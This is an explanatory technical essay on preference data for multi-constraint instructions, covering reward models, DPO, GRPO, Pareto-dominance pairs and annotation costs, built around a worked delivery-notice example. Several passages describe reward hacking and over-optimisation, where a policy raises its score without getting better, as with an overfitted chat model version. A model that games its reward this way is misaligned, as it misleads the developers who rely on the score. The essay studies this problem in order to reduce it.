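# Preference Data for Complex Instructions: Why It Is Scarce, What It Costs and How It Is Synthesised

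## Preference pairs and instructions with many requirements

Preference data are records of which of two answers to the same request is better. Developers of large language models use them late in training, once a model can predict text and imitate example answers, to bring its behaviour closer to what people want. The basic unit is the preference pair, which consists of an instruction and two answers, the better one marked as chosen and the worse one as rejected. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that developers work this way because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The chosen answer only has to be better than the rejected one, and a model can learn from a well-labelled pair even when both answers are wrong.

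A complex instruction is a request with several requirements, called constraints, that one answer must meet together, such as a length limit and a tone. It can be unclear which of two answers to such a request is better, because one may be better in some respects and worse in others.

Training on human comparisons took its modern form in 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's choices between short video clips to train agents in Atari games and simulated robotics. OpenAI applied the method to language from 2019, first to continue and summarise texts and then, with InstructGPT in 2022, to follow instructions in general. The method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Human annotators supplied most of the comparisons in those years, but language models now do much of the labelling. Part of the reward now comes from programs that check an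 answer directly and from rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria for one instruction.

### The delivery notice

Suppose that a shop gives a model the following instruction, together with an order record which shows that the customer paid in advance.

> Write a notice to a customer whose delivery will be late. Use at most 80 words and exactly three bullet points. Keep the tone formal. Give the new delivery date, 12 March. Do not apologise. If the order was prepaid, mention refunds.

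The model produces two answers.

**Answer A**

> Dear customer,
>
> We apologise for the delay to your order.
>
> - The new delivery date is 12 March.
> - Your order remains reserved and requires no action.
> - As you paid in advance, you may request a refund.

**Answer B**

> Dear customer,
>
> Your order will arrive later than planned.
>
> - The new delivery date is 12 March.
> - Your order remains reserved and requires no action.
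> - Our service team is available to answer questions.

Answer A contains an apology. Answer B leaves out the refund. Everything else is in order:

| Constraint | How to check it | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 80 words | Count the words | Met (35) | Met (32) |
| Three bullet points | Count the bullets | Met | Met |
| Formal tone | Judgement | Met | Met |
| New date of 12 March | Search for the date | Met | Met |
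| No apology | Word search, then judgement | Broken | Met |
| Refunds, if prepaid | Order record, then the text | Met | Broken |

A manager who wants no admission of fault would pick B, while someone who cares most about the customer's money would pick A. Each answer meets five of the six constraints, so counting constraints does not rank them. Neither answer Pareto-dominates the other, since it would have to meet every constraint that the other meets and at least one more.

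Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) formalise the task in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*. An instruction $x$ carries a set of constraints $c_1, \dots, c_m$, and a check $V(y, c_i)$ returns 1 if the answer $y$ meets constraint $c_i$ and 0 if it does not. A correct answer must meet every constraint, so their procedure multiplies the results, and a single failure makes the product 0. Answers A and B both score 0, so the rule rightly excludes them from the set of correct answers, but it does not rank one above the other.

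The constraints in the table differ in how far a program can check them. Word count, bullets and date are hard constraints, which code can verify. Formal tone is a soft constraint, which a person or a judge model has to assess (a judge model is a language model that decides whether an answer meets a constraint, or which of two answers is better). The ban on apologies falls between the two. A search for "sorry" and "apologise" catches Answer A, but it would miss "we deeply regret the inconvenience" and wrongly flag a sentence stating that no apology is due. Li and colleagues build their training pairs from hard constraints only, which makes the checking more reliable but leaves out much of what people ask for.

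Constraints also combine in different ways. Most of those in the delivery notice apply at once. The text must be short and formal, and it must contain the date. A sequence adds an order. If the shop wants the new date first, the refund next and the contact details last, a notice with the right contents in the wrong order fails. A conditional constraint, such as the refund clause, applies only in certain cases. Its check has to begin with the order record, because a program that looked for the word "refund" in every notice would reject correct notices to customers who had not yet paid.

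Models satisfy all the constraints in an instruction much less often than they satisfy individual constraints. On a test set of 200 altered instructions, Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, met 65.0% of the individual constraints before any further training, but satisfied only 42.5% of the instructions in full.

### From pairs to a score

The classic route from pairs to a better model goes through a reward model, which takes an instruction and an answer and returns a single number. Nobody tells the reward model what the number should be. It has to find numbers that fit the annotators' choices, and for this it needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that an annotator prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ at

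$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%.

Training then adjusts the reward model so that the choices in the data become as probable as possible. For each pair with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

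$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the reward model already scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13 and the model changes little. If it scores the chosen answer two points below, the loss is about 2.13 and the correction is large.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to one instruction therefore leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. So a delivery notice and a poem that both score 3 may differ in quality.

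A preference pair records which answer won but not why, and this loss of detail matters more for complex instructions. Suppose the annotator picks Answer A over Answer B because of the refund. The reward model can fit this pair equally well by raising the score of notices that mention refunds, notices that apologise, or notices that are three words longer. Other pairs have to rule out the wrong explanations.

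Close comparisons are also hard for a reward model to learn. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and rated how much better their choice was. On the helpfulness test pairs, the reward model for helpfulness agreed with annotators on 80.7% of those they had rated "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of those rated "negligibly better" or "unsure", where guessing would give 50%. Meta's researchers attributed the difficulty to annotators' subjectivity and to the fine details that separate similar answers. Notices A and B differ in details of this kind.

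### How reinforcement learning uses the score

With a reward model in place, human annotators can step back. The language model writes an answer to an instruction, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The standard aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

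Here $\pi$ is the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before this stage. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of the reference, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing into a few high-scoring replies.

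Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was long the usual algorithm for this step. A common newer choice is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With both, the developer has to run several models together and generate new answers throughout training.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model and without generating answers during training. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any given reward, the policy that maximises the expression above has a known form:

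$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In words, the best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and raises those of the high-reward answers. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is why nobody can use the formula directly. But one can turn the equation round and solve it for the reward:

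$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry rule needs only the difference between two rewards for the same instruction, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the probabilities of the two answers under two models:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

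The first fraction is the chosen answer's current probability divided by its probability before training, and the second is the same ratio for the rejected answer. The loss falls as the first fraction grows relative to the second. Each update raises the probability of the chosen text and lowers that of the rejected text, more strongly when the model currently ranks the pair in the wrong order.

If $\beta = 0.1$ and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen notice by 4 and lowered that of the rejected notice by 6, the gap is 10, multiplying by $\beta$ gives 1, and the loss is about 0.31. The loss is the same if both log-probabilities have fallen, by 5 for the chosen notice and by 15 for the rejected one, because the gap is still 10. Lambert describes how, in practice, DPO often makes both answers less probable and pushes the rejected one down further. Researchers do not understand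 well where the lost probability goes, but it may go to answers that appear nowhere in the data.

DPO also does not account for the strength of a preference. The loss has the same form whether the rejected notice broke five constraints or one. DPO became popular anyway because it needs less computing and is easier to get working, and Lambert still recommends that most practitioners start with it, using synthetic preference data.

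### Whose answers go into the pairs

A preference pair is on-policy when its answers come from the model being trained. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also counts answers from a recent checkpoint (a recently saved version of the model). Lambert notes that the term is also used more loosely, for answers from any model in the same family.

Developers prefer on-policy pairs because training should act on what the model actually writes. A DPO update changes the probability of two texts, and if the model would hardly ever produce either of them, the update may do little for the answers it does produce. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that a reward model is at first the best available fit to human preferences on the starting policy's answers, but training moves the policy towards other answers, on which the reward model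 is no longer the best fit. Its scores then push the policy in a somewhat wrong direction. More data from the starting policy cannot fix this as long as the reward model is an imperfect approximation of human preference. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) likewise links reward models with fixed training data to reward hacking, in which the policy finds answers that score well without being good.

Preference pairs become less useful as the model changes. In the delivery notice example, once the model has stopped writing "we apologise", training it on a pair where that phrase decides the preference has little further effect. By then the model may have started writing "we regret any inconvenience", which appears in none of the old pairs.

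For Llama 2, Meta addressed this problem by collecting comparisons in weekly batches and gathering new ones from the latest model before each new round of tuning. This is expensive. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* notes the cost of consulting a human or a reward model throughout training, and describes a compromise in which developers generate one batch of on-policy pairs before training and mix it with older data. Old pairs can still be used, and Meta's researchers kept public datasets in their mixture because they saw no harm from them.

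*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which covers fifteen versions of a social chat model in production between January 2024 and April 2025, reports one such failure. The reward model scored version 12's answers higher than the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, well above the usual 50 to 65%. On internal prompts the figure dropped to 43.7%, and in a live test the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The developers concluded that version 12 had overfitted to the reward model, and from then on they treated a win rate above 65% as a warning. This is one failure in one product, and engagement is different from following instructions, but the theory predicts this divergence between the score and the outcome.

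The evidence that on-policy pairs work better is mixed. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, used DPO to train three small models from 2023 and 2024, either on ready-made answers from a public dataset or on each model's own (on-policy) answers. The same preference model labelled both sets. They then measured the change in win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general chat requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 9.5 points from its own answers and 3.1 from the ready-made ones, while Zephyr-7B gained 5.6 from its own and 12.7 from the ready-made ones. Phi-2 lost 1.6 points on its own answers and barely changed on the ready-made ones. But after a first round on ready-made pairs, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from a second round on its own answers, compared with 3.0 from a second round on ready-made pairs. Sun and colleagues infer that a model first needs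 varied answers from elsewhere, and benefits from its own answers only once they are good enough.

Some recent open models depart from the on-policy rule entirely. Lambert reports that Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, were trained on chosen answers from Qwen 3 32B and rejected answers from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. This approach is based on Delta Learning, the idea that the difference between the two answers matters more than which models wrote them.

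## Why usable pairs become rare, and what reinforcement learning loses

If a model learns from the difference between two answers, as in Delta Learning, the preferred answer should be better wherever the two differ. Each constraint that a user adds makes it more likely that the preferred answer will be better on some constraints and worse on others, as with notices A and B.

### Pareto dominance

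Pareto dominance picks out the pairs whose difference points one way. As before, $V(y, c_i)$ is 1 if answer $y$ meets constraint $c_i$ and 0 if it does not. Answer $y$ dominates answer $y'$ if

$$V(y, c_i) \ge V(y', c_i) \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad V(y, c_i) > V(y', c_i) \text{ for at least one } i.$$

Suppose the model writes two more delivery notices. Answer C mentions the refund and does not apologise, while Answer D apologises and leaves the refund out. C dominates the other three, and A and B both dominate D. People may disagree about whether the refund matters more than the apology, but anyone who cares about both will prefer C to A and A to D.

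The definition allows ties, which is necessary to keep enough pairs. *GPDPO* (2026), which uses dominance within reinforcement learning, reports 52,631 dominance relations between answers from training a small Qwen model with separate rewards for correctness and length. Of these, 88% involved a tie on one of the two rewards, so a rule requiring improvement on both would have discarded them. With yes-or-no constraints, such a rule would be close to useless, because one answer would have to meet every constraint and the other none.

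Many developers use a looser rule and choose whichever answer meets more constraints. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, explain the risk with an example in which an instruction has six constraints. The chosen answer meets the first four, and the rejected answer meets the last three. The chosen answer therefore breaks the fifth and sixth constraints, which the rejected answer meets. Since DPO acts on whole texts, the model may learn not to follow those two constraints.

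This noise grows with the number of constraints on which the two answers differ. If each answer is equally likely to win any of those constraints, and the label goes to the answer with more wins, the chosen answer loses 25% of them on average when there are three and about 34% when there are seven. The label is still right more often than not, and the errors partly cancel over a large dataset, but the developer needs more pairs to teach the same thing.

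Discarding mixed pairs also removes information about trade-offs between criteria. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) argues that a single better-or-worse label necessarily loses this information too. In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), models trained with DPO only on pairs without conflict missed large parts of the Pareto front, the set of best available compromises. This matters when goals compete, for example when a user wants a full explanation in 50 words, but it matters less for the delivery notice, where one answer can meet all six constraints.

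Conflicts are common even with few criteria. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) counted them in two public datasets. In BeaverTails, which labels helpfulness and harmlessness separately, the preferred answer differs between the two in more than half of the pairs. In HelpSteer, which rates several qualities, the share of conflicting pairs is above 10% for every combination of qualities and rises as more are combined.

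### How quickly usable pairs run out

A simple model shows how the share of usable pairs falls as instructions get longer. Suppose an instruction has $n$ constraints and each answer meets each constraint with probability $p$, independently across constraints and answers. The probability that an answer fails a given constraint is then $q = 1 - p$.

On a single constraint, the first of two answers wins with probability $pq$, by meeting the constraint while the second fails it. The second wins with the same probability, and the two tie with probability $1 - 2pq$.

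The first answer is at least as good everywhere if it loses no constraint, which has probability $(1-pq)^n$. This includes the case where the two answers tie on everything, with probability $(1-2pq)^n$, and that case has to come out because neither answer is then better. Either answer may be the winner, so the chance that one dominates the other is

$$2\left[(1-pq)^n - (1-2pq)^n\right].$$

A value of $p = 0.75$ is realistic for a mixed set of models. In *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a human-checked test set for judge models, answers from 16 language models met 74.6% of the constraints. The table gives the results for $p = 0.75$ and for a stronger model with $p = 0.95$.

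| Chance of meeting each constraint | Constraints | One answer dominates | Tie on every constraint | Each wins at least one | A single answer meets all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5 | 52% | 10% | 39% | 24% |
| 75% | 10 | 23% | 1% | 76% | 6% |
| 75% | 20 | 3% | under 0.1% | 97% | 0.3% |
| 95% | 5 | 35% | 61% | 4% | 77% |
| 95% | 10 | 49% | 37% | 14% | 60% |
| 95% | 20 | 48% | 14% | 38% | 36% |

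If a model meets each constraint 75% of the time, half of all random answer pairs are usable with five constraints and almost none with twenty. A developer can partly compensate by sampling more answers. Eight answers form 28 pairs, which should include about one usable pair per instruction even with twenty constraints.

A bigger problem is that fewer of those pairs have a winner that meets every constraint as the number of constraints grows. With five constraints, about 70% of the dominance pairs have such a winner, but with twenty, only about 20% do. The other winners still break some constraints, though fewer than the losers. To find one fully compliant answer, the developer would have to sample about 4 answers on average with five constraints, 18 with ten and 315 with twenty.

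Better models ease this shortage for long instructions. When a model meets each constraint 95% of the time, nearly half of the pairs with twenty constraints are usable, and about 95% of those have a fully compliant winner. With five constraints, however, the stronger model produces fewer usable pairs than the weaker one, because both of its answers usually meet every constraint. Developers then have to write longer or harder instructions to get answers that differ in compliance.

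Violations also become harder to find reliably as answers improve. A judge might catch 80% of real violations and wrongly flag 5% of the constraints that an answer meets. If answers break a quarter of their constraints, 84% of this judge's flags would be correct. If they break one in twenty, only 46% would be. Real judges may do worse still, since Wen and colleagues found that judges became less accurate as the quality of the answers rose.

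Huang and colleagues measured the shortage by having Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, answer each of 5,000 queries five times. They then tried to build a preference pair from each set of answers. In 77% of cases they got two answers with different scores. In 63%, the chosen answer was no worse than the rejected one on any constraint. A fully compliant chosen answer was available for 59% of the queries with fewer than five constraints, but for only 23% of those with five or more. When a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, revised the best answer in each set, the share of fully compliant answers rose to 81% for queries with fewer than five constraints, but only to 28% for those with five or more.

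*IF-RewardBench* offers a rougher check on the formula. Its instructions have 5.4 constraints on average, and Wen and colleagues collected eight answers to each. Human reviewers confirmed about 11 dominance relations per instruction, or 39% of the 28 possible pairs. They kept 71.2% of the relations they reviewed, so the share before review was probably around 54%, compared with the formula's 49%. The agreement may be partly luck, because an instruction whose answers produced no dominance relation could not enter the benchmark.

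### Where the independence assumption fails

The formula treats constraints as independent. If they are, multiplying their individual success rates should give the rate at which answers meet all of them. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Instructions Multiply* on models from 2024 and early 2025, using 216 writing tasks with between one and ten compatible constraints. Programs checked every constraint.

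Harada and colleagues measured each of ten constraints on its own and multiplied the rates to predict the rate for all ten together. The prediction was off by 34 percentage points on average, but the error fell to 2 points when they measured each constraint with the other nine present. Independence is therefore a good approximation for constraints of this kind, but $p$ falls as constraints are added.

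The success rate sometimes falls very far as requirements are added. In a companion test on code, Gemini 1.5 Pro respected a limit on line length 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, and 20% of the time alongside five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from 97% to 2%. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* reports that the best of 20 models reached 68% accuracy on a business report with 500 required keywords. The value of $p$ in the table is the success rate at the given length, so a developer who measures it on short instructions will overestimate the supply of good pairs.

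Harada and colleagues left out conditional rules, multi-step procedures and anything that requires judging meaning. They also chose constraints that do not conflict. In the delivery notice, the 80-word limit and the refund clause each make the other slightly harder to meet, because the clause uses up some of the words.

Constraints also differ in difficulty, which makes dominance pairs more common and fully compliant answers rarer. Suppose a model always meets five of ten constraints and meets each of the other five half of the time. The average is still 75%, but one answer now dominates the other in 41% of pairs instead of 23%, because only five constraints can cause a conflict. The chance of full compliance drops from 6% to 3%.

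Finally, two answers from the same model resemble each other. A model that apologises in one delivery notice will probably apologise in the next. This similarity creates more ties and fewer conflicts than the table predicts. It matters a good deal for reinforcement learning, which depends on differences between answers.

### Imperfect winners in DPO

A dominance pair correctly shows DPO which answer is better, but DPO also needs a good answer to train towards. *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem with ignoring how good the two answers are. If a judge scores the chosen answer 9 out of 10 and the rejected one 8, the best policy for that pair alone always produces the first and never the second, so it unlearns an answer that was almost as good.

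The opposite mistake is to reinforce a poor answer because it won its pair. Suppose one chosen answer scores 9, another scores 1, and both beat an answer that scores 0. The pairs don't compare the two winners, so a policy that writes the 1-point answer half the time fits the data as well as one that never writes it.

Long instructions make both mistakes more likely. With twenty constraints and $p = 0.75$, most chosen answers violate at least one constraint, and a DPO update raises the probability of the violation along with the rest of the answer. Zhang and colleagues address this by putting the judge's score in the prompt during training and asking for the top score afterwards. This improved DPO's results on several general benchmarks, but they did not test complex instructions specifically.

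### When all answers in a group score alike

GRPO does not need pairs, but it still learns by comparing the answers in a group, and it too can be left with no differences to learn from.

For each instruction, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, which receive the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

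Suppose the reward is 1 for meeting every constraint and 0 otherwise, and one of eight answers succeeds. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The successful answer gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every $r_i - \mu$ is zero and so is every advantage. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then contributes nothing to the update. If the developer uses a KL penalty, only that penalty remains.

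*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) presents this partly as a strength, since GRPO automatically concentrates training on instructions at the limit of the model's ability. With long instructions, though, very little of the data may be at that limit.

If a single answer succeeds with probability $s$, the chance that all $G$ rewards are alike is

$$s^G + (1-s)^G,$$

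as *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) sets out. For complex instructions, $s$ is the probability $p^n$ of meeting everything. With $p = 0.75$ and eight answers, the chance of at least one success is about 89% for five constraints, 37% for ten and 2.5% for twenty. So with twenty constraints, roughly 39 out of 40 groups teach the model nothing. A strong model has the reverse problem on easy instructions. If it meets a single constraint 95% of the time, all eight answers succeed in 66% of groups.

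The problem is worse when a model tends to repeat the same mistake. Its eight attempts are then less likely to include a success than eight independent ones, so the real chance is lower than these figures.

Several methods try to avoid or make use of such groups. According to *EP-GRPO* (2026), DAPO detects groups with identical rewards and samples replacements. This keeps every update informative, but *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that DAPO can drop a group only after the model has written all of its answers. In the example with twenty constraints, the developer would have to generate about 320 answers to get one usable group of eight. GRESO uses rewards from earlier passes through the data to predict which prompts will give identical rewards, and skips them. RL-ZVP keeps these groups and derives an advantage from the model's uncertainty about each token (a word or piece of a word).

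Developers can also start with shorter instructions. In *Instructions are all you need*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) broke each instruction into versions with one to five constraints and trained on those with the fewest constraints first. Without this curriculum, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model received sparser rewards and scored 1.9 to 4.0 points lower on five benchmarks. The curriculum helped even though the reward, an average over constraints, already gave credit for partial success.

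### MDP-GRPO

An average of this kind gives an answer that meets five of six constraints a higher score than one that meets four. Under the independence model, it should almost eliminate uniform groups, in which every answer has the same score. With five constraints and $p = 0.75$, fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight answers would be uniform. Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *MDP-GRPO*, nevertheless report that uniform groups are common early in training, which suggests that answers from one model are far from independent.

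They identify three faults in GRPO when rewards take only a few values. In zero-variance collapse, the model learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all the same. In low-variance amplification, the rewards are nearly the same, and dividing by their small standard deviation exaggerates minor differences. In mean-centring blindness, the advantage does not reflect how good the group is overall.

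Suppose GRPO scores a group of eight delivery notices. If seven meet five of the six constraints and one meets all six, the best notice gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. GRPO assigns the same advantages when seven notices meet no constraints and the eighth meets either all six or only one, so the advantages don't distinguish a nearly perfect group from one that fails almost entirely.

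The remedy has three main parts. To make answers in a group more varied, Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues sample them at different temperatures (the setting that controls randomness), for example 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 in a group of four. They also add a second advantage that compares each answer with a fixed standard instead of with its group:

$$\delta_i = 2\sqrt{C}\,(r_i - 0.5),$$

where $C$ is the number of constraints and $r_i$ the share that the answer meets. The standard is an imaginary answer that meets each constraint with a probability of one half. Because $\delta_i$ does not depend on the other answers, it survives when all of them score the same. Finally, a curve inspired by prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses, limits the size of both advantages and makes the penalty for a bad answer larger than the bonus for a good one. The training then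 mixes the two, normally with a weight of 0.2 on the fixed standard. An optional fourth part penalises movement away from the reference model more strongly when the advantage is negative.

Choosing one half means that training can reinforce a group of notices that all contain a violation. If all eight notices meet five of six constraints, ordinary GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, but the new formula gives each about +0.22. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues advise against a more demanding standard, halfway between the group's average and the full score, because it made training unstable and lowered the reward.

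They trained two small models from 2024 on 3,000 prompts, each with one to six constraints that a program could check. The table shows the share of prompts on which the model met every constraint, with groups of eight answers. IFEval and FollowBench are public benchmarks for following instructions. The third test is their own set of 500 prompts.

| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | MDP-GRPO | Best partial version |
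|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, IFEval | 45.1% | 62.4% | 64.1% | 65.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, own test | 18.8% | 29.0% | 32.8% | 33.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, FollowBench | 52.9% | 53.2% | 57.4% | 59.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, IFEval | 46.8% | 58.5% | 59.8% | 62.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, own test | 20.8% | 24.8% | 25.2% | 25.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, FollowBench | 59.8% | 58.9% | 59.1% | 59.9% |

Most of the improvement on IFEval comes from ordinary GRPO. The full method adds between 0.2 and 4.2 points over GRPO. In every row, some version with only one or two of the method's parts does better than the full method. On FollowBench, the Llama model was slightly worse after training with GRPO or MDP-GRPO than before.

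The abstract of *MDP-GRPO* claims a gain of up to 5.0% in strict constraint satisfaction for the Llama model, but no such gain appears in the results. On IFEval, the strict gain over GRPO is 1.3 points with groups of eight and 2.0 points with groups of four. The share of individual constraints met, a softer measure, rose by 5.2 points with groups of eight.

The results for longer prompts fit the diagnosis better. With five constraints, a version that combined the fixed standard with the prospect-theory curve satisfied every constraint on about 20% of prompts, compared with about 12% for ordinary GRPO. The fixed standard also reduced the share of uniform groups during training. The gains were largest for format, punctuation and length, and small for constraints that depend on knowledge, such as the choice of language. The evidence supports the claim that uniform groups waste training signal,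 but this remedy's benefit is modest and has been measured only on models with two and three billion parameters.

### When the reward model learns style

When no program can check a constraint, a developer may use a reward model trained on preference pairs from general chat. Its scores are continuous, so exact ties are rare, but the scores may reflect something other than compliance with the constraint.

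The two answers in a general chat pair nearly always differ in length, layout, warmth and fluency, but only occasionally in whether they obey an explicit constraint. A reward model can therefore predict most labels correctly by learning which style people like, without checking any constraints. The problem is worse when the answers come from models of different strength. If a strong model wrote every chosen answer and a weak model every rejected one, the reward model may be able to tell them apart by fluency alone, even where the chosen answer also followed the instruction better.

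For this reason, Wen and colleagues took all answers to an instruction from a single model. Their reviewers also removed pairs in which the answers differed greatly in style or the rejected answer was better written. On the remaining pairs, no dedicated reward model had a rank correlation above 0.2 with the human ordering, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is consistent with the reward models having learned style instead of compliance, but the test does not show what they learned.

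Optimisation can turn a small bias in the score into a large change in behaviour. Suppose a reward model gives 0.85 points for a polished style, which corresponds to a 70% chance of winning a comparison, and 0.35 points for leaving out an apology. A polished notice with an apology then scores half a point higher than a plain notice without one. This predicts only a mild preference among annotators, who would choose the polished notice 62% of the time.

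In the derivation of DPO, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward lead of half a point multiplies the odds of the polished notice by $e^5$, or about 148. If the model could write only these two notices, and they were equally likely before training, the one that follows the instruction would appear less than 1% of the time afterwards. A larger $\beta$ weakens this effect, but it also weakens the influence of the reward model's correct judgements.

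This is reward over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it stands for stops improving or falls, as with the twelfth version of the chat model in *CharacterFlywheel*. For complex instructions, the shortage of dominance pairs increases this risk, because the training data contains few comparisons from which the reward model can learn that a well-written notice with an apology is worse than the same notice without it.

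### Whether the shortage causes the weakness

Models follow long instructions poorly, and good preference pairs for such instructions are rare, but the difficulty of the task alone could explain both. To show that the shortage itself does harm, an experiment would have to vary only the amount or quality of the pairs.

Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sets of 5,000 preference pairs. The sets differed in how many constraints separated the chosen answer from the rejected one. On SysBench, a benchmark of five-turn conversations with rules set in advance, the model followed 69.9% of instructions in full when the gap was three or more constraints, 70.3% when it was two, and 67.7% when it was one. They attribute the drop at one constraint to errors by the judge model, since a single mistake can reverse the label of a pair that differs on only one constraint.

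Another experiment varied the number of pairs. Adding more ordinary DPO pairs made almost no difference, as the share of instructions followed in full was 66.7% after 5,000 pairs, 67.6% after 15,000 and 66.8% after 20,000. The paper's own method, which rewrites the instruction until the chosen answer meets all of it, gave 70.9%, 69.8% and 71.3% with the same numbers of pairs, so 5,000 of its pairs did better than 20,000 ordinary ones.

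This comparison is weaker evidence for quality over quantity than it looks, because it changes several things at once. In the new pairs, the winner dominates, the gap is larger and the instruction is different, and the loss function has an extra term for the size of the gap. The experiment also covers only one small model, and all the answers came from the same model family.

Studies of general tasks support part of the argument. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* concludes that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen answer and less on the rejected answer. If this holds for complex instructions, the lack of fully compliant answers should harm results more than the lack of dominance pairs in itself. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) compared 21 preference datasets and found that the choice of rejected answer is also critical. The best results came from rejected answers about two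 standard deviations below the average reward for the prompt.

The evidence for the causal claim is therefore mostly indirect. A cleaner test would keep the instructions, number of pairs, chosen answers and loss fixed, and change only the rejected answers. In one dataset, each chosen answer would meet every constraint that the rejected answer meets and at least one more. In the other, it would meet more constraints in total but fail some that the rejected answer meets.

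## What human comparisons cost

Such an experiment requires deciding, for each pair, which answer is better and whether it does worse than the other on any constraint. Developers have traditionally paid people to do this when no program can. Most of the cost is for reading time. An annotator needs about a minute to compare two short chat replies and about seven minutes to compare two long answers to a difficult question.

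### From contract to delivery

A developer can hire annotators directly or buy comparisons from a data vendor. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* describes a market in which vendors are short of capacity. They favour large budgets and well-known customers, so a new team may have to wait. However, they often discount the first batches to win the business. Their standard terms often forbid the buyer from publishing the data. Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

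The buyer and the vendor then agree on instructions for the annotators. These long documents set priorities and deal with awkward cases, and outsiders rarely see them. OpenAI released its instructions for InstructGPT in 2022 and later deleted them, but Lambert recovered a copy and links to it in *Lecture 8* of his course.

When instructions are complex, the labels depend heavily on this document. Before anyone labels Answers A and B, the shop's developer has to decide whether a missing refund is worse than an apology, whether "we regret the delay" counts as an apology, and what annotators should do when each answer breaks one constraint. Otherwise, annotators will apply their own priorities, and the label will depend on who receives the pair.

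The rating scale also affects the data. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without one, which Anthropic used in its early work. The eight-point scale forces annotators to choose between A and B even if they consider them equally good. Developers usually keep only the winner of each comparison for training, so a forced choice between equals looks the same as a clear preference.

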